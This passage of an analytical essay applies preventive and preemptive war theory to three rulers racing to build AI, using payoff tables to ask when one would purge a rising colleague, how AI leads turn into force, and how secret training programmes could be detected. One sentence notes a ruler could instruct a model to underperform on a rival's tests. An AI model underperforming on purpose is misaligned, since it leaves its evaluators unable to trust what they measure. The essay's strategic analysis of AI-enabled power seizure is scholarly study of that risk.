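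The difference between the two is also a matter of degree. Levy noted that the less time a declining state has to rebuild its strength or find another solution, the more its situation resembles preemption. If A's systems improved over five years, B and C could try to catch up, negotiate or look for allies. If they expected him to pull ahead in three weeks, they would have almost no time for any of this. Their motive would still be preventive, but they would probably behave much as if A were about to attack.

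### Growth, surprise and both together

The same pair of rulers can face growth without surprise, surprise without growth, or both. Suppose A and B are very patient, each has an even chance of winning today, and a fight destroys 10% of the prize. If A's chance of winning will grow by Δ next year and striking first is worth *f*, then waiting lets A's chance rise from *p* − *f* to *p* + Δ + *f*. Putting this into Powell's general condition gives:

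(Δ + 2*f*)(1 − *d*) > *d*

| Situation | Δ | *f* | (Δ + 2*f*)(1 − *d*), compared with 0.10 | Who wants to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, surprise doesn't help | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 | B, at some point before A grows |
| No growth, surprise helps a lot | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | A and B, at once |
| Slow growth, surprise doesn't help | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 | Nobody |
| No growth, surprise helps a little | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 | Nobody |
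| Slow growth, surprise helps a little | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | B |

In the first situation, fighting now gives B 45% of the prize on average. By next year, A will be able to secure 63% by fighting, so B can't count on more than 37%. B therefore wants to fight now, but he can first threaten A openly and demand that A stop, because a warning doesn't reduce B's chance of winning.

The second situation gives the same result of 0.18, but each ruler needs 54% of the prize to hold back. Neither is growing, and neither has offended the other. A warning would be a serious mistake because it would let the other ruler go first.

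The last row is the most worrying, because the growth and the first-strike advantage would each be harmless alone. B can get about 49% by striking now. If he waits, A could secure about 56% by striking next year, leaving B with at most 44%. Levy also thought that having both motives at once was particularly destabilising. B and C might therefore tolerate A's growth for years and then purge him when somebody invents a better way to disable a rival's drones, even though his growth hasn't accelerated.

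### Why the rising ruler might strike first

A has the most to gain from waiting. If nobody attacks him, he will be stronger next year, so on the preventive argument alone he should never start a fight now. But if he suspects that B is planning a preventive purge, he also has to consider what happens if B attacks first.

Let *r* be the probability, in A's view, that B will strike before A's growth is complete. If A strikes now, he wins with probability *p* + *f*. If he waits, B strikes with probability *r* and A's chance is *p* − *f*. Otherwise A grows, and he can strike next year with a chance of *p* + Δ + *f*. Striking now is better for A if:

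*r* > Δ / (Δ + 2*f*)

With the numbers in the last row of the table, A should strike if he thinks B is more likely than not to attack him. If *f* were 0.10 instead of 0.04, a 29% chance would be enough. If surprise didn't help at all, A would never strike first, however sure he was that B was coming. (This assumes that waiting is worth only what A could win by fighting next year. If he expects a generous settlement instead, he will put up with more risk.)

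Faster growth makes A more willing to wait, because he has more to lose by fighting early. But it also gives B a stronger reason to attack, and if A understands this, *r* will rise. It is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

A and B could try to talk each other out of a purge. Fearon discussed a milder version of the preemption problem, in which neither state wants to attack unless it expects the other to, and thought the two should be able to solve it by communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested that even rational opponents could go to war because each feared that the other was afraid. Powell later argued that this doesn't happen between rational adversaries. But if A's capabilities are growing quickly, B has a reason to purge him beyond the fear of being attacked, and would deny planning a purge whether or not he was.

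There is little evidence on how often rising powers think this way. German leaders before the First World War worried that Britain might destroy their growing navy in port, much as it had seized the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. But Levy observed that most historical studies of preventive war look only at the declining side. His list of questions that still needed research included whether rising states fear a preventive attack and whether they consider striking first.

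A could also learn that B and C have started meeting without him. His AI systems are as good as before, but his chance of surviving a purge has fallen, so he now has a reason to act before they finish organising. Levy's earlier article cites Frederick the Great, who started a war to stop a hostile coalition from forming. Levy thought such cases blur the distinction between preventive and preemptive action, since the more certain the coalition becomes, the sooner its target expects an attack.

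It is difficult to tell afterwards which kind of purge took place, because the ruler who strikes first may be the one who wanted to avoid a fight. In 1914, German leaders who wanted to stop Russia's rise insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. The German chancellor worried about England's reaction and believed that the Social Democrats would fund only a defensive war. B could similarly provoke A into moving his guards, then tell C that he had no choice but to purge A.

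### When guarding against a colleague costs too much

The cost of permanent deterrence is a separate motive for fighting. It can lead A and B to fight when they spend more on guarding against each other than a fight would destroy, even if neither's capabilities are growing and a surprise attack would bring no advantage.

Powell's full condition shows that spending can also cause a fight when it is lower than that. Let *m*A and *m*B be the fractions of the total that A and B spend on guarding. Let *g* be the difference between A's chance of winning if he arms for an attack while B keeps his usual guard, and his chance if B does this to him. For very patient rulers, at least one of them prefers to fight if:

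*d* < *m*A + *m*B + (1 − *d*)*g*

Suppose a fight destroys 10% of the prize and the two rulers together spend 6% on guarding. They would keep the peace if *g* were zero. But if *g* is 0.05, the right-hand side comes to 0.105, which is more than the 0.10 a fight destroys, and peace fails. In this case, a ruler who tires of paying for guards also counts on finishing his preparations first.

Eisenhower's 1953 letter shows how this motive differs from fear of an attack. Powell noted that Eisenhower apparently believed the United States would be able to deter the Soviet Union, so only the cost of deterrence worried him. But he also had a preventive motive, because he was considering a war before the Soviet Union acquired a large nuclear force. The United States never launched that war, so the letter shows only that a leader took the argument seriously.

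If A is not growing stronger and B has no new first-strike advantage, this motive gives B no particular reason to act this year. He would save about as much by removing A later, apart from what he spends on guards in the meantime, so he can wait until A is ill or has quarrelled with C. This makes the purge less urgent, but also harder for A to see coming, because A's own strength does not have to change first.

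### How common the two motives are

Fearon thought that preventive motives were historically more common and more important than preemptive ones. He quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Taylor's claim depends on a loose definition of preventive war, since a preventive motive can be one of several behind a war.

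Levy did not count preventive wars in his 1987 article. He argued that it is more useful to treat the preventive motive as one contributing cause than to treat preventive war as a type of war, because classifying wars this way requires deciding how important the motive must be before a war qualifies. By 2011, he still could not think of a single war that the preventive motive alone had been enough to cause.

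Bismarck, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", blocked his generals' demands for one on several occasions. German leaders turned down similar demands in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912. They went to war in 1914, when the pressure was stronger and the army had more political influence. Predicting a preventive war every time German generals asked for one would have been wrong far more often than right. Levy also pointed out that Britain did not attack the United States when the Americans were overtaking it at the end of the nineteenth century.

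Preemptive wars are easier to count, because they require fear of an attack in the near future. The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Even the First World War is a doubtful case. Fearon argued that leaders did not become concerned about the military advantages of striking first until late in the crisis of 1914, and that they weighed these against the political disadvantages of being the one to attack.

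These findings probably apply better to preventive purges than to preemptive ones. B and C have many of the same reasons to hesitate as Bismarck did, because a purge is a gamble and A's growth may stall. But first-strike advantages are likely to be much larger among rulers than among states, since a surprise attack can easily defeat one man but can rarely defeat a whole country in a morning. The political consequences of striking first might still hold B back, because C will wonder whether he is next.

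## When a lead in AI becomes a lead in force

So far, A's chance of winning a fight has gone up simply because his AI systems were improving. But a better model can't arrest anyone by itself. A needs computers to run it, machines or software it can act through, and a way past whatever protects B. He also must be confident that it will work when used against a colleague. If any of these is missing, his lead in AI may not become a lead in force.

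### From a better model to a won fight

A first needs computing power, mostly for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Chips running experiments can't also be used to analyse surveillance footage or break into networks, so A has to give up some strength now to be stronger later. If he puts all his computing power into research, he is weak just when B and C have most reason to attack him.

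The ruler then has to turn the model into military force, a step Fearon discusses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If AI came up with a brilliant way to make drone swarms work, people would still have to set up factories and production lines, and a military would then have to learn to use the drones. Both tasks involve thousands of small decisions that people and departments disagree about. In the same collection, Karl Mueller assumes that human-level AI would take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces.

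A may be quicker than this because he is equipping a security force rather than an army, and if his officials are AI systems that obey him, they won't fight over budgets. But he still needs metal, motors and time for testing. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, summarises an argument by Epoch researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho that big predictions about AI often consider only how capable the models become and neglect how hard the predicted technology is to build. They were writing about nanotechnology and spacecraft, but the point also applies to drone factories.

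A ruler can use a lead in AI for hacking without building factories. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, according to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. Defenders benefit too, since some of Anthropic's partners were using the model to find and fix such bugs. If B's systems are a few months behind A's, B will probably find many of the same vulnerabilities in his own software, but A will have had a few months to exploit them.

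B can also disconnect his guard robots from every network, as Fearon recommends for nuclear command systems. This would make the robots harder to hack, but also harder to update and coordinate.

Finally, A's systems have to work against a colleague. Drones built to defend the country might not fire on B's guards, particularly if B's engineers wrote some of the drones' software. A can rehearse on dummies but can't fully test the systems before the purge.

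Delays at these steps don't necessarily make A safer. If turning better models into force takes an extra year, B faces the same choice a year later. The delay helps only if A's lead disappears in the meantime, or if the rulers use the time to reach a settlement.

### What a lead is worth in a fight

To see how a lead in capability might change the odds, suppose A and B start out equal, leaving C aside. A's capabilities double every four months and B's every six. After a year, A's have doubled three times and B's twice, so A's are at 8 times the starting level and B's at 4. The ratio of A's capabilities to B's, *R*, is 2. After two years they are at 64 and 16 times the starting level, and *R* is 4.

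A contest function, a formula economists use for fights and other competitions, turns this ratio into A's chance of winning:

*p* = *R*ᵐ / (1 + *R*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures how much an advantage in capability counts. If *m* is 1, a ruler with twice the capability has two-to-one odds of winning. If *m* is zero, capability makes no difference. If *m* is very large, whoever is even slightly ahead almost always wins.

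| *m* | A's chance today | After one year | After two years | Shift in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

If a fight destroys 10% of the prize, very patient rulers fight when they expect a shift of more than 0.11. The first year's shift alone exceeds this when *m* is above about 0.65, which includes the cases where *m* is 1 or 2 but not 0.5.

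Rulers have a stronger motive to fight when they look further ahead. With *m* at 0.5, the shift over two years is 0.17, enough to make very patient rulers fight. Rulers with a discount factor of 0.9 who start equal would need a first-year shift of about 0.18 to fight, so when *m* is 1 they just about tolerate the first year. But over two years, the test from the earlier section gives 0.9² × 0.80 − 0.5, or about 0.15, which is more than the 0.11 they can tolerate.

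The shift is also fastest at the beginning. With *m* at 1, A gains 17 percentage points in the first year, 13 in the second and 9 in the third. B therefore loses ground fastest while the two are still nearly equal and he has a good chance of winning.

Now suppose C is included again, is exactly as capable as B, and adds his capabilities to B's. With *m* at 1, A's chance against both of them is 0.33 today, 0.50 after a year and 0.67 after two. The first-year shift is again 0.17, but the second-year shift is now just as large. B and C are stronger together and so have more to lose by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would now fight on the first-year shift alone, though only barely (0.9 × 0.50 − 0.33 is about 0.117, against a threshold of 0.111).

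All of this depends on *m*, whose value is unknown. It might be high if the fight is a hacking contest in which one side's software takes over the other's machines. Bunkers, loyal human guards and large stocks of ammunition would lower it. It could also change from year to year as new weapons appear.

Capability has no natural unit either. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. One could count 14 points as one doubling or ten, and *m* would have to change to match. A's lead is easier to measure in time. After one year, B has reached the level A reached at eight months, so B is four months behind. After two years, he is eight months behind.

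### How long leads last

Gaps of this size exist between real AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

However, a steady gap gives B little preventive motive. If he stays four months behind, *R* stays at 2 and A's chance of winning stops rising. But if A's lead grew from four months to 14, the two ends of the Chinese range, *R* would rise from 2 to about 11, assuming a four-month doubling time. With *m* at 1, A's chance of winning would rise from 0.67 to 0.92.

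Leads at the very front are much shorter. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median one stayed there for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, but no later model has led for even 100 days. If A, B and C overtook one another this often, B could wait for his turn in the lead.

Epoch AI's count makes leads look shorter than they are because it tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other for 96 and 98 days, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

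There are also several reasons to expect rulers' leads to behave differently from companies' leads:

- Companies sell access to their models, and some publish them outright. A would probably keep his best systems secret, so B would learn less from them.
- Engineers can leave one company for another and take their ideas along. A can forbid his to leave.
- A company that falls behind can usually try again with its next model. A ruler who falls behind for seven weeks may not get another chance.
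- Rulers can rob each other. If B's police control the building where A keeps his models, B could copy them in a night.

The first three make a lead more durable or more dangerous, and the last makes it less so. Open-weight models would also help B. If they stay four months behind the published frontier and A isn't far ahead of it, B can always download a model nearly as good as A's. In the example, this would keep *R* at about 2 as long as B had enough chips. But B would depend on foreign companies to keep publishing their models, and on A not to cut off B's supply of chips.

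Given the delays described earlier, A's lead has to last longer than it takes him to turn it into force. A seven-week lead is of little use if the drones take two years to build, but it could be enough to break into B's network, so a ruler with a short lead is more likely to use it for hacking.

### Whether leads compound

A would be much harder to catch if his AI systems helped him build better ones. AI companies already report something like this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models. Fortune (2026), citing it, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase. Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

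OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI, an outside research group, measured a smaller increase. The share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.

Writing more code does not necessarily speed up progress, and these companies also have more staff and chips than they used to. Anthropic says it has not reached recursive self-improvement, by which it means an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without help.

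Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback is. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no further growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimates imply a loop with the following steps:

1. If research effort increases by 1%, algorithms eventually become about 1% more efficient.
2. That makes AI systems better by about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's index.
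3. Better AI systems then increase research effort again. If each point adds 15%, then 0.065 points add about 1%, and the loop has reproduced the original improvement.

The threshold is therefore about 15% per point. The actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The best available Claude model had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

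The estimate is very rough. The authors think a fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a smaller gain would mean even weaker feedback. But they think the feedback is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Feedback below the threshold can still magnify an advantage. At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in A's research leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. If A has more chips than B, feedback increases the advantage those extra chips give A.

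In the model, below the threshold, a ruler's rate of improvement falls as his systems get better. If A starts ahead of B and they have the same chips and staff, A therefore improves more slowly in percentage terms, and B gradually catches up. Above the threshold, A improves faster than B, and B never catches up. If the rulers are below the threshold, as estimated, A can't keep pulling further ahead just by having been first. To do that, he needs an advantage in chips or staff that keeps growing.

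Several things could slow the feedback. Research needs experiments, and experiments need chips however capable the AI is. Some gains also have a ceiling. Software that already runs at 50% of the greatest possible efficiency can only double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to produce growth spurts that fade once the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck. B would still be at risk, because a spurt only has to last long enough for one purge.

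They also think that, for now, acceleration is more likely in tasks with easily checked results, such as mathematics and software, than across the whole economy. Acceleration in those tasks may be enough for A to break into B's drones, since he doesn't need a better health service or faster economic growth to do that.

Rulers may have another source of feedback that the model doesn't include. Once A is slightly stronger, he can demand some of B's chips, which make him stronger still, as territory does in one of Powell's models. This loop doesn't need AI to do any research, and it could start with a fairly small lead.

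B may not know whether A has crossed the threshold. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without crossing it.

### Claims of a decisive advantage

Some writers expect that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI could defeat everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons.

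In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two conditions that must hold for a lead in AI to become a lead in force. Military capability has to jump rather than improve gradually, because rivals can keep up with gradual improvement through their own projects. The AI also has to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons. They assume both conditions without arguing for them, to show that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters were right.

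They also argue that whoever controls such a system would gain unprecedented power inside his own country. If so, A might become decisively stronger than B and C long before their country became decisively stronger than any other.

Fearon doubts the second condition. With nuclear weapons, a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why North Korea is quite safe from invasion even though its population is only 7% of America's and its economy is tiny by comparison. AI would remove that safety only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

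A first strike on a nuclear power would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to succeed in an operation nobody could test beforehand, and the enemy could add decoys. A state with effective missile defences could still be attacked with small nuclear bombs smuggled into its cities.

Fearon concludes that a conventionally weaker nuclear state can still resist on the matters it cares about most. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. If he is right, even a very large lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

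### A co-ruler with no deterrent

B has this protection only if he can seriously harm A after A attacks him. The nuclear weapons that deter foreign invaders don't deter A from arresting B. Even if B controlled some of them, he could use them to deter A only by threatening to bomb the country he helps to rule, and quite possibly the city he lives in. A might not believe that threat, though B would have less reason to hold back if he expected to be shot.

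A purge is also a much simpler operation than a nuclear first strike. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole plan works about 0.004% of the time. With ten steps, it works about 90% of the time. A has to find B and disable his guards, and he may already know B's daily routine.

Some of Fearon's other reassurances are also weaker for purges than for wars. He expects AI to favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground while better sensors and weapons track them. But A and B may work in the same building, so A may have no open ground to cross. Fearon also suggests that hacking could make everyone slightly more cautious, since nobody planning an attack could be sure that his own systems would work. But this depends on both sides being about equally good at hacking. He thinks a side that could clear its own systems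 of intruders while disabling the other's communications could gain a great deal, at least briefly. A brief advantage might be enough for A to carry out a purge.

Fearon had no answer to one threat: AI that could work out how to brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear command system. He thought such an AI would cause problems far bigger than nuclear ones. But A can threaten or bribe B's guards without exotic technology, as plotters have always done, and AI might help him choose which guards to approach.

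B could try to deter an attack by keeping loyal forces far from the capital, or by programming his machines to wreck the data centres if he is killed. This raises *d*, the damage a fight would do, and if *d* reaches 0.5, even very patient rulers won't fight over a shift in power. B would stay alive, but he might still have to hand over his ministries one at a time.

Any such deterrent has to survive the first hour of an attack. States hide their missiles in submarines, but B can't stay hidden and still govern. He could make his location harder to predict by tossing coins to decide where to sleep. Fearon points out that even superintelligent AI can't predict a coin toss it has no information about.

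Foreign governments are unlikely to rescue B. If the country has nuclear weapons, they would be afraid to invade it, whoever was in charge. The weapons would therefore protect A from foreign intervention even while he was removing B.

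## Acting on uncertain signs of a colleague's progress

So far, A's strength has grown automatically each year, and B and C have known exactly how fast his systems were improving. Real rulers would know much less. A would have to decide to train a stronger system, and he could try to keep that decision secret. B might notice an odd purchase of chips and hear a rumour from an engineer, and would then have to decide whether this is enough evidence to purge A.

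### When the rising ruler can choose not to rise

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this problem for states in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, one state decides whether to arm. Its rival receives an imperfect signal of that decision and then chooses whether to attack before any new weapons are ready.

A simplified version for rulers uses the same quantities as before. B also acts for C, and both sides are very patient. A would win a fight today with probability 0.4, and a fight destroys 10% of the prize. A can spend the equivalent of 5% of the prize on a training programme that raises his chance of winning by 0.3. As in Powell's condition, B keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. The table gives each side's expected share of the prize.

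| | A doesn't build | A builds |
|---|---|---|
| B waits | A 0.36, B 0.64 | A 0.58, B 0.37 |
| B tries to purge A | A 0.36, B 0.54 | A 0.31, B 0.54 |

(The figures for a purge are averages, since B's attempt fails 40% of the time.)

If B can see what A is doing, nobody fights. If A built, B would purge him, because B would get 0.54 by purging and only 0.37 otherwise. A would then get 0.31, less than the 0.36 he gets by not building. So A doesn't build, and B has no reason to purge him.

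A smaller programme also leads to peace. If it raised A's chance of winning by only 0.08, B would get about 0.57 by tolerating it, slightly more than he could expect from a purge, so A would build and B would let him. A larger prospective gain makes B more willing to purge A, but A can see this and is therefore less willing to build. This is why, in Debs and Monteiro's model, a chosen build-up doesn't lead to war as long as the rival can see it. Full information didn't help when A's growth was automatic, because he couldn't stop it.

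AI progress is partly chosen and partly automatic. A can decide against a large training run, but chips that he ordered two years ago will keep arriving, and his existing systems will keep finding better algorithms. If this automatic progress is already more than B can tolerate, A would have to give something up to be safe, because refraining from new projects wouldn't be enough.

The threat also works only if A is safe when he obeys it. He is safe in the table because B prefers 0.64 to 0.54. If B had a large first-strike advantage, or wanted to stop paying for guards, he might purge A anyway, and then A might as well build.

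### Building in secret

Suppose B's spies catch a secret training programme 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If B purged A only when he had evidence, A would start one. He would have a 40% chance of going undetected and gaining 0.27, so his expected gain would be about 0.11, more than the 0.05 he gives up to run the programme.

But if B were sure that A was building, he would purge him without waiting for evidence. And if A were sure of being purged whatever he did, he would save himself the cost of the programme, in which case B would have no reason to purge him. No pair of predictable choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side has to be somewhat unpredictable:

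- B purges A without any evidence about 54% of the time. This leaves A with just enough chance of success to cover the cost of building.
- A builds about 60% of the time. When B's spies find nothing, there is then a 37% chance that A is building anyway, and at that level B does equally well by purging and by waiting.

The result is a purge attempt in 70% of cases. In about three out of ten of these attempts, A wasn't building anything.

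Less destructive purges make this worse for innocent rulers. If a fight destroyed 2% of the prize instead of 10%, A would be much more careful, building only 15% of the time. B would still purge him without evidence about 57% of the time, because a small suspicion would be enough. About 79% of purge attempts would then target a ruler who wasn't building. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch one against a rival that isn't arming.

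Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked a much weaker country on ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have. The case fits the model fairly well, but the invasion had other motives, and historians still disagree about how much the weapons mattered.

The percentages are better read as each ruler's uncertainty about the other than as the odds of a random choice. The simplified version also leaves out A's fear of death or prison. When A builds in secret, the chance that B will try to purge him rises from 54% to 81%, so a frightened A would build less often than the percentages indicate.

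Better detection would solve the problem in this model, but B's spies would need to catch more than about 81% of secret programmes to deter A from starting one.

### How sure is sure enough

Spies also report things that aren't happening. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that A has a secret programme. His spies raise the alarm 80% of the time if the programme exists and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Out of 100 such situations, A has a programme in 20, and the spies detect 16 of them. In the other 80, they raise 8 false alarms. An alarm is therefore right in 16 cases out of 24, or two-thirds of the time.

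If B initially puts the chance that A has a programme at only 5%, the same alarm from the same spies is much less likely to be right. Out of 1,000 such cases, the spies catch 40 of the 50 real programmes and raise 95 false alarms about the other 950, so an alarm is right about three times in ten. A's reputation therefore protects him by lowering B's initial estimate, even though it doesn't change what the spies see.

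Whether three in ten is enough depends on what B stands to gain and lose. Let *q* be the probability that A is building. If he is, a purge gains B Δ(1 − *d*) − *d*, and if he isn't, it costs B *d*. B does better by purging if:

*q*Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

This is the earlier condition for very patient rulers, with *q*Δ in place of Δ. B treats a 50% chance of a 0.3 shift in power the same as a guaranteed shift of 0.15. The table gives the smallest *q* at which he would act.

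| Shift that B fears (Δ) | A purge destroys 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 14% | 35% | 74% | never |
| 0.3 | 7% | 18% | 37% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 11% | 22% | 50% |

If B fears a shift of 0.3 and a purge would destroy 10% of the prize, he acts on an alarm that is right two times in three but ignores one that is right three times in ten. If he can arrest A while destroying little of the prize, he acts on both, although the second is usually wrong. He would act on even less reliable alarms if he expected A to bargain hard once A was strong.

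A mistake of this kind can be rational. If B thinks that missing a real programme would be ten times as bad for him as removing an innocent colleague, it makes sense for him to purge A on a 10% suspicion. Better reasoning, including by his AI advisers, wouldn't stop him, and it might make him readier to act if he had been giving A the benefit of the doubt out of friendship.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with repeated checks. If B's spies check every month and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, an innocent A has a 72% chance of setting off at least one in a year. B can protect him by waiting for a second sign. Starting from a 5% suspicion, two independent alarms raise *q* to about 77%. But the second alarm may come from the same engineer who caused the first, and would then add very little evidence. And if A's programme takes only seven weeks, waiting a month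 uses up more than half of that time.

### Why AI progress is hard to judge from outside

A spy can judge a nuclear power's strength fairly well by counting its missiles. In the opening chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that AI has no such visible indicator. The progress that matters is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, and an owner can copy code, conceal it or show only selected parts.

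Civilian and military uses of AI are also hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that the two are deeply integrated and often identical, so monitoring would require access to a state's military and economic secrets. Similarly, a system that ruler A bought to schedule police patrols could also be used to schedule ruler B's arrest.

B has some advantages over a foreign spy. Kreps lists computing hardware and patterns of energy use among the things outsiders can track. B shares a power grid with A, so he can read A's electricity meter every hour, and some of A's engineers probably used to work for him. Suppose this raises his detection rate to 95% and cuts false alarms to 5%. If his suspicion was 5% before an alarm, the alarm is now right half the time, up from three times in ten.

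However, B can't tell from the electricity meter what A's computers are doing. A data centre that is running surveillance may use as much power as one that is training a new model. Final training runs are a small part of research computing, so B could also miss the important one among the experiments. Even a perfect record of A's computing power would leave out better algorithms, which let him get more from the same chips. A himself may not know what a new model can do until his engineers have tested it for some time.

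It is also unclear what B should look for. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the American think tank RAND, criticises the idea that states could restrain each other by threatening to attack AI projects. It doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. With nuclear weapons, a state can at least decide to act before its rival builds a first bomb. A's systems improve a little every month, so B has no clear way to tell when its last chance to act has come.

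The essay's other objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This applies much less to colleagues, because B may need to reach only one person.

### Hiding strength and inventing it

A has a reason to hide a training programme, since B can't punish what he doesn't know about. But a ruler whose systems have fallen behind has a reason to exaggerate what they can do. If C's drones are mostly useless, he will want his colleagues to believe they work, because otherwise they may start taking his ministries.

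If colleagues believe that a ruler is strong today, they expect a purge to fail. But if they believe that he will be much stronger next year, they have a reason to purge him now. Every ruler would therefore like the others to think that he is already strong and has stopped improving, which is hard to fake convincingly. If ruler C demonstrates an impressive new drone, ruler B may conclude that C is dangerous to attack, or that C is improving faster than anyone realised.

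Iraq before 2003 shows how a bluff of this kind can go wrong. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer after his capture that he had been more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to let inspectors return. He may have been making excuses, but if he was telling the truth, the uncertainty he thought protected him from Iran helped bring on the American-led invasion. A ruler with two colleagues has the same difficulty, because B is likely to learn of anything the ruler shows C to frighten him.

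B can't learn much by asking A about his latest model, or even by testing it, since A could instruct the model to do badly on B's tests. Proper inspection might help, but it has its own problems. Without inspection, B should expect signs that A is weak to be less reliable than information A would have preferred to hide. For example, a large chip order that A tried to conceal is better evidence of his progress than anything he announces.

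### What makes leaders attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most direct study of this problem among states. Burdette and Demelash ask whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

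RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* uses four variables, which Clark (2025) sets out in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. The last column of the table extends them to co-rulers, whom the study doesn't discuss.

| Variable | How it affects states | Co-rulers |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Risk rises if leaders expect a sudden, decisive and lasting advantage. It falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces. | Much the same, but a ruler needs a smaller advantage to remove one man than to defeat a country. |
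| How well an attack would work | Leaders attack if they think force would stop their relative decline. | Probably better, since one arrest might be enough. But A's models could survive him, and whoever takes them over becomes the next rising ruler. |
| What an attack would cost | Spreading out and hardening data centres raises the cost, and so does the danger of a general war. | Usually lower, because a foreign deterrent doesn't protect A from his colleagues. |
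| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders may fear a later war, or only excessive demands from a stronger rival. | Unclear. The rulers know one another well, but losing is usually final. |

The low absolute probability is therefore the finding that applies least well to these rulers. If states hold back because an attack is expensive and might fail, B has less reason to hold back. A purge may still be unlikely, but an estimate for nuclear powers is poor evidence about three men who work in the same building.

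The finding about monopolies probably applies better here, and it makes the leading ruler the dangerous one. Suppose A has pulled ahead and has a 0.7 chance of winning, but expects B and C to catch up within a year and reduce it to 0.5. If a fight destroys 10% of the prize, a very patient ruler will fight to prevent any drop larger than 0.11. A expects a drop of 0.2, so he has a preventive reason to purge his colleagues. He is also less uncertain than B, because he has already tested his own system, while B would have to guess about a system that A may not have built.

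### Beliefs about AI

According to a passage Clark quotes from the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These beliefs raise the risk even if they are false. Clark points out that this creates an awkward choice for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI could become may make leaders more willing to attack.

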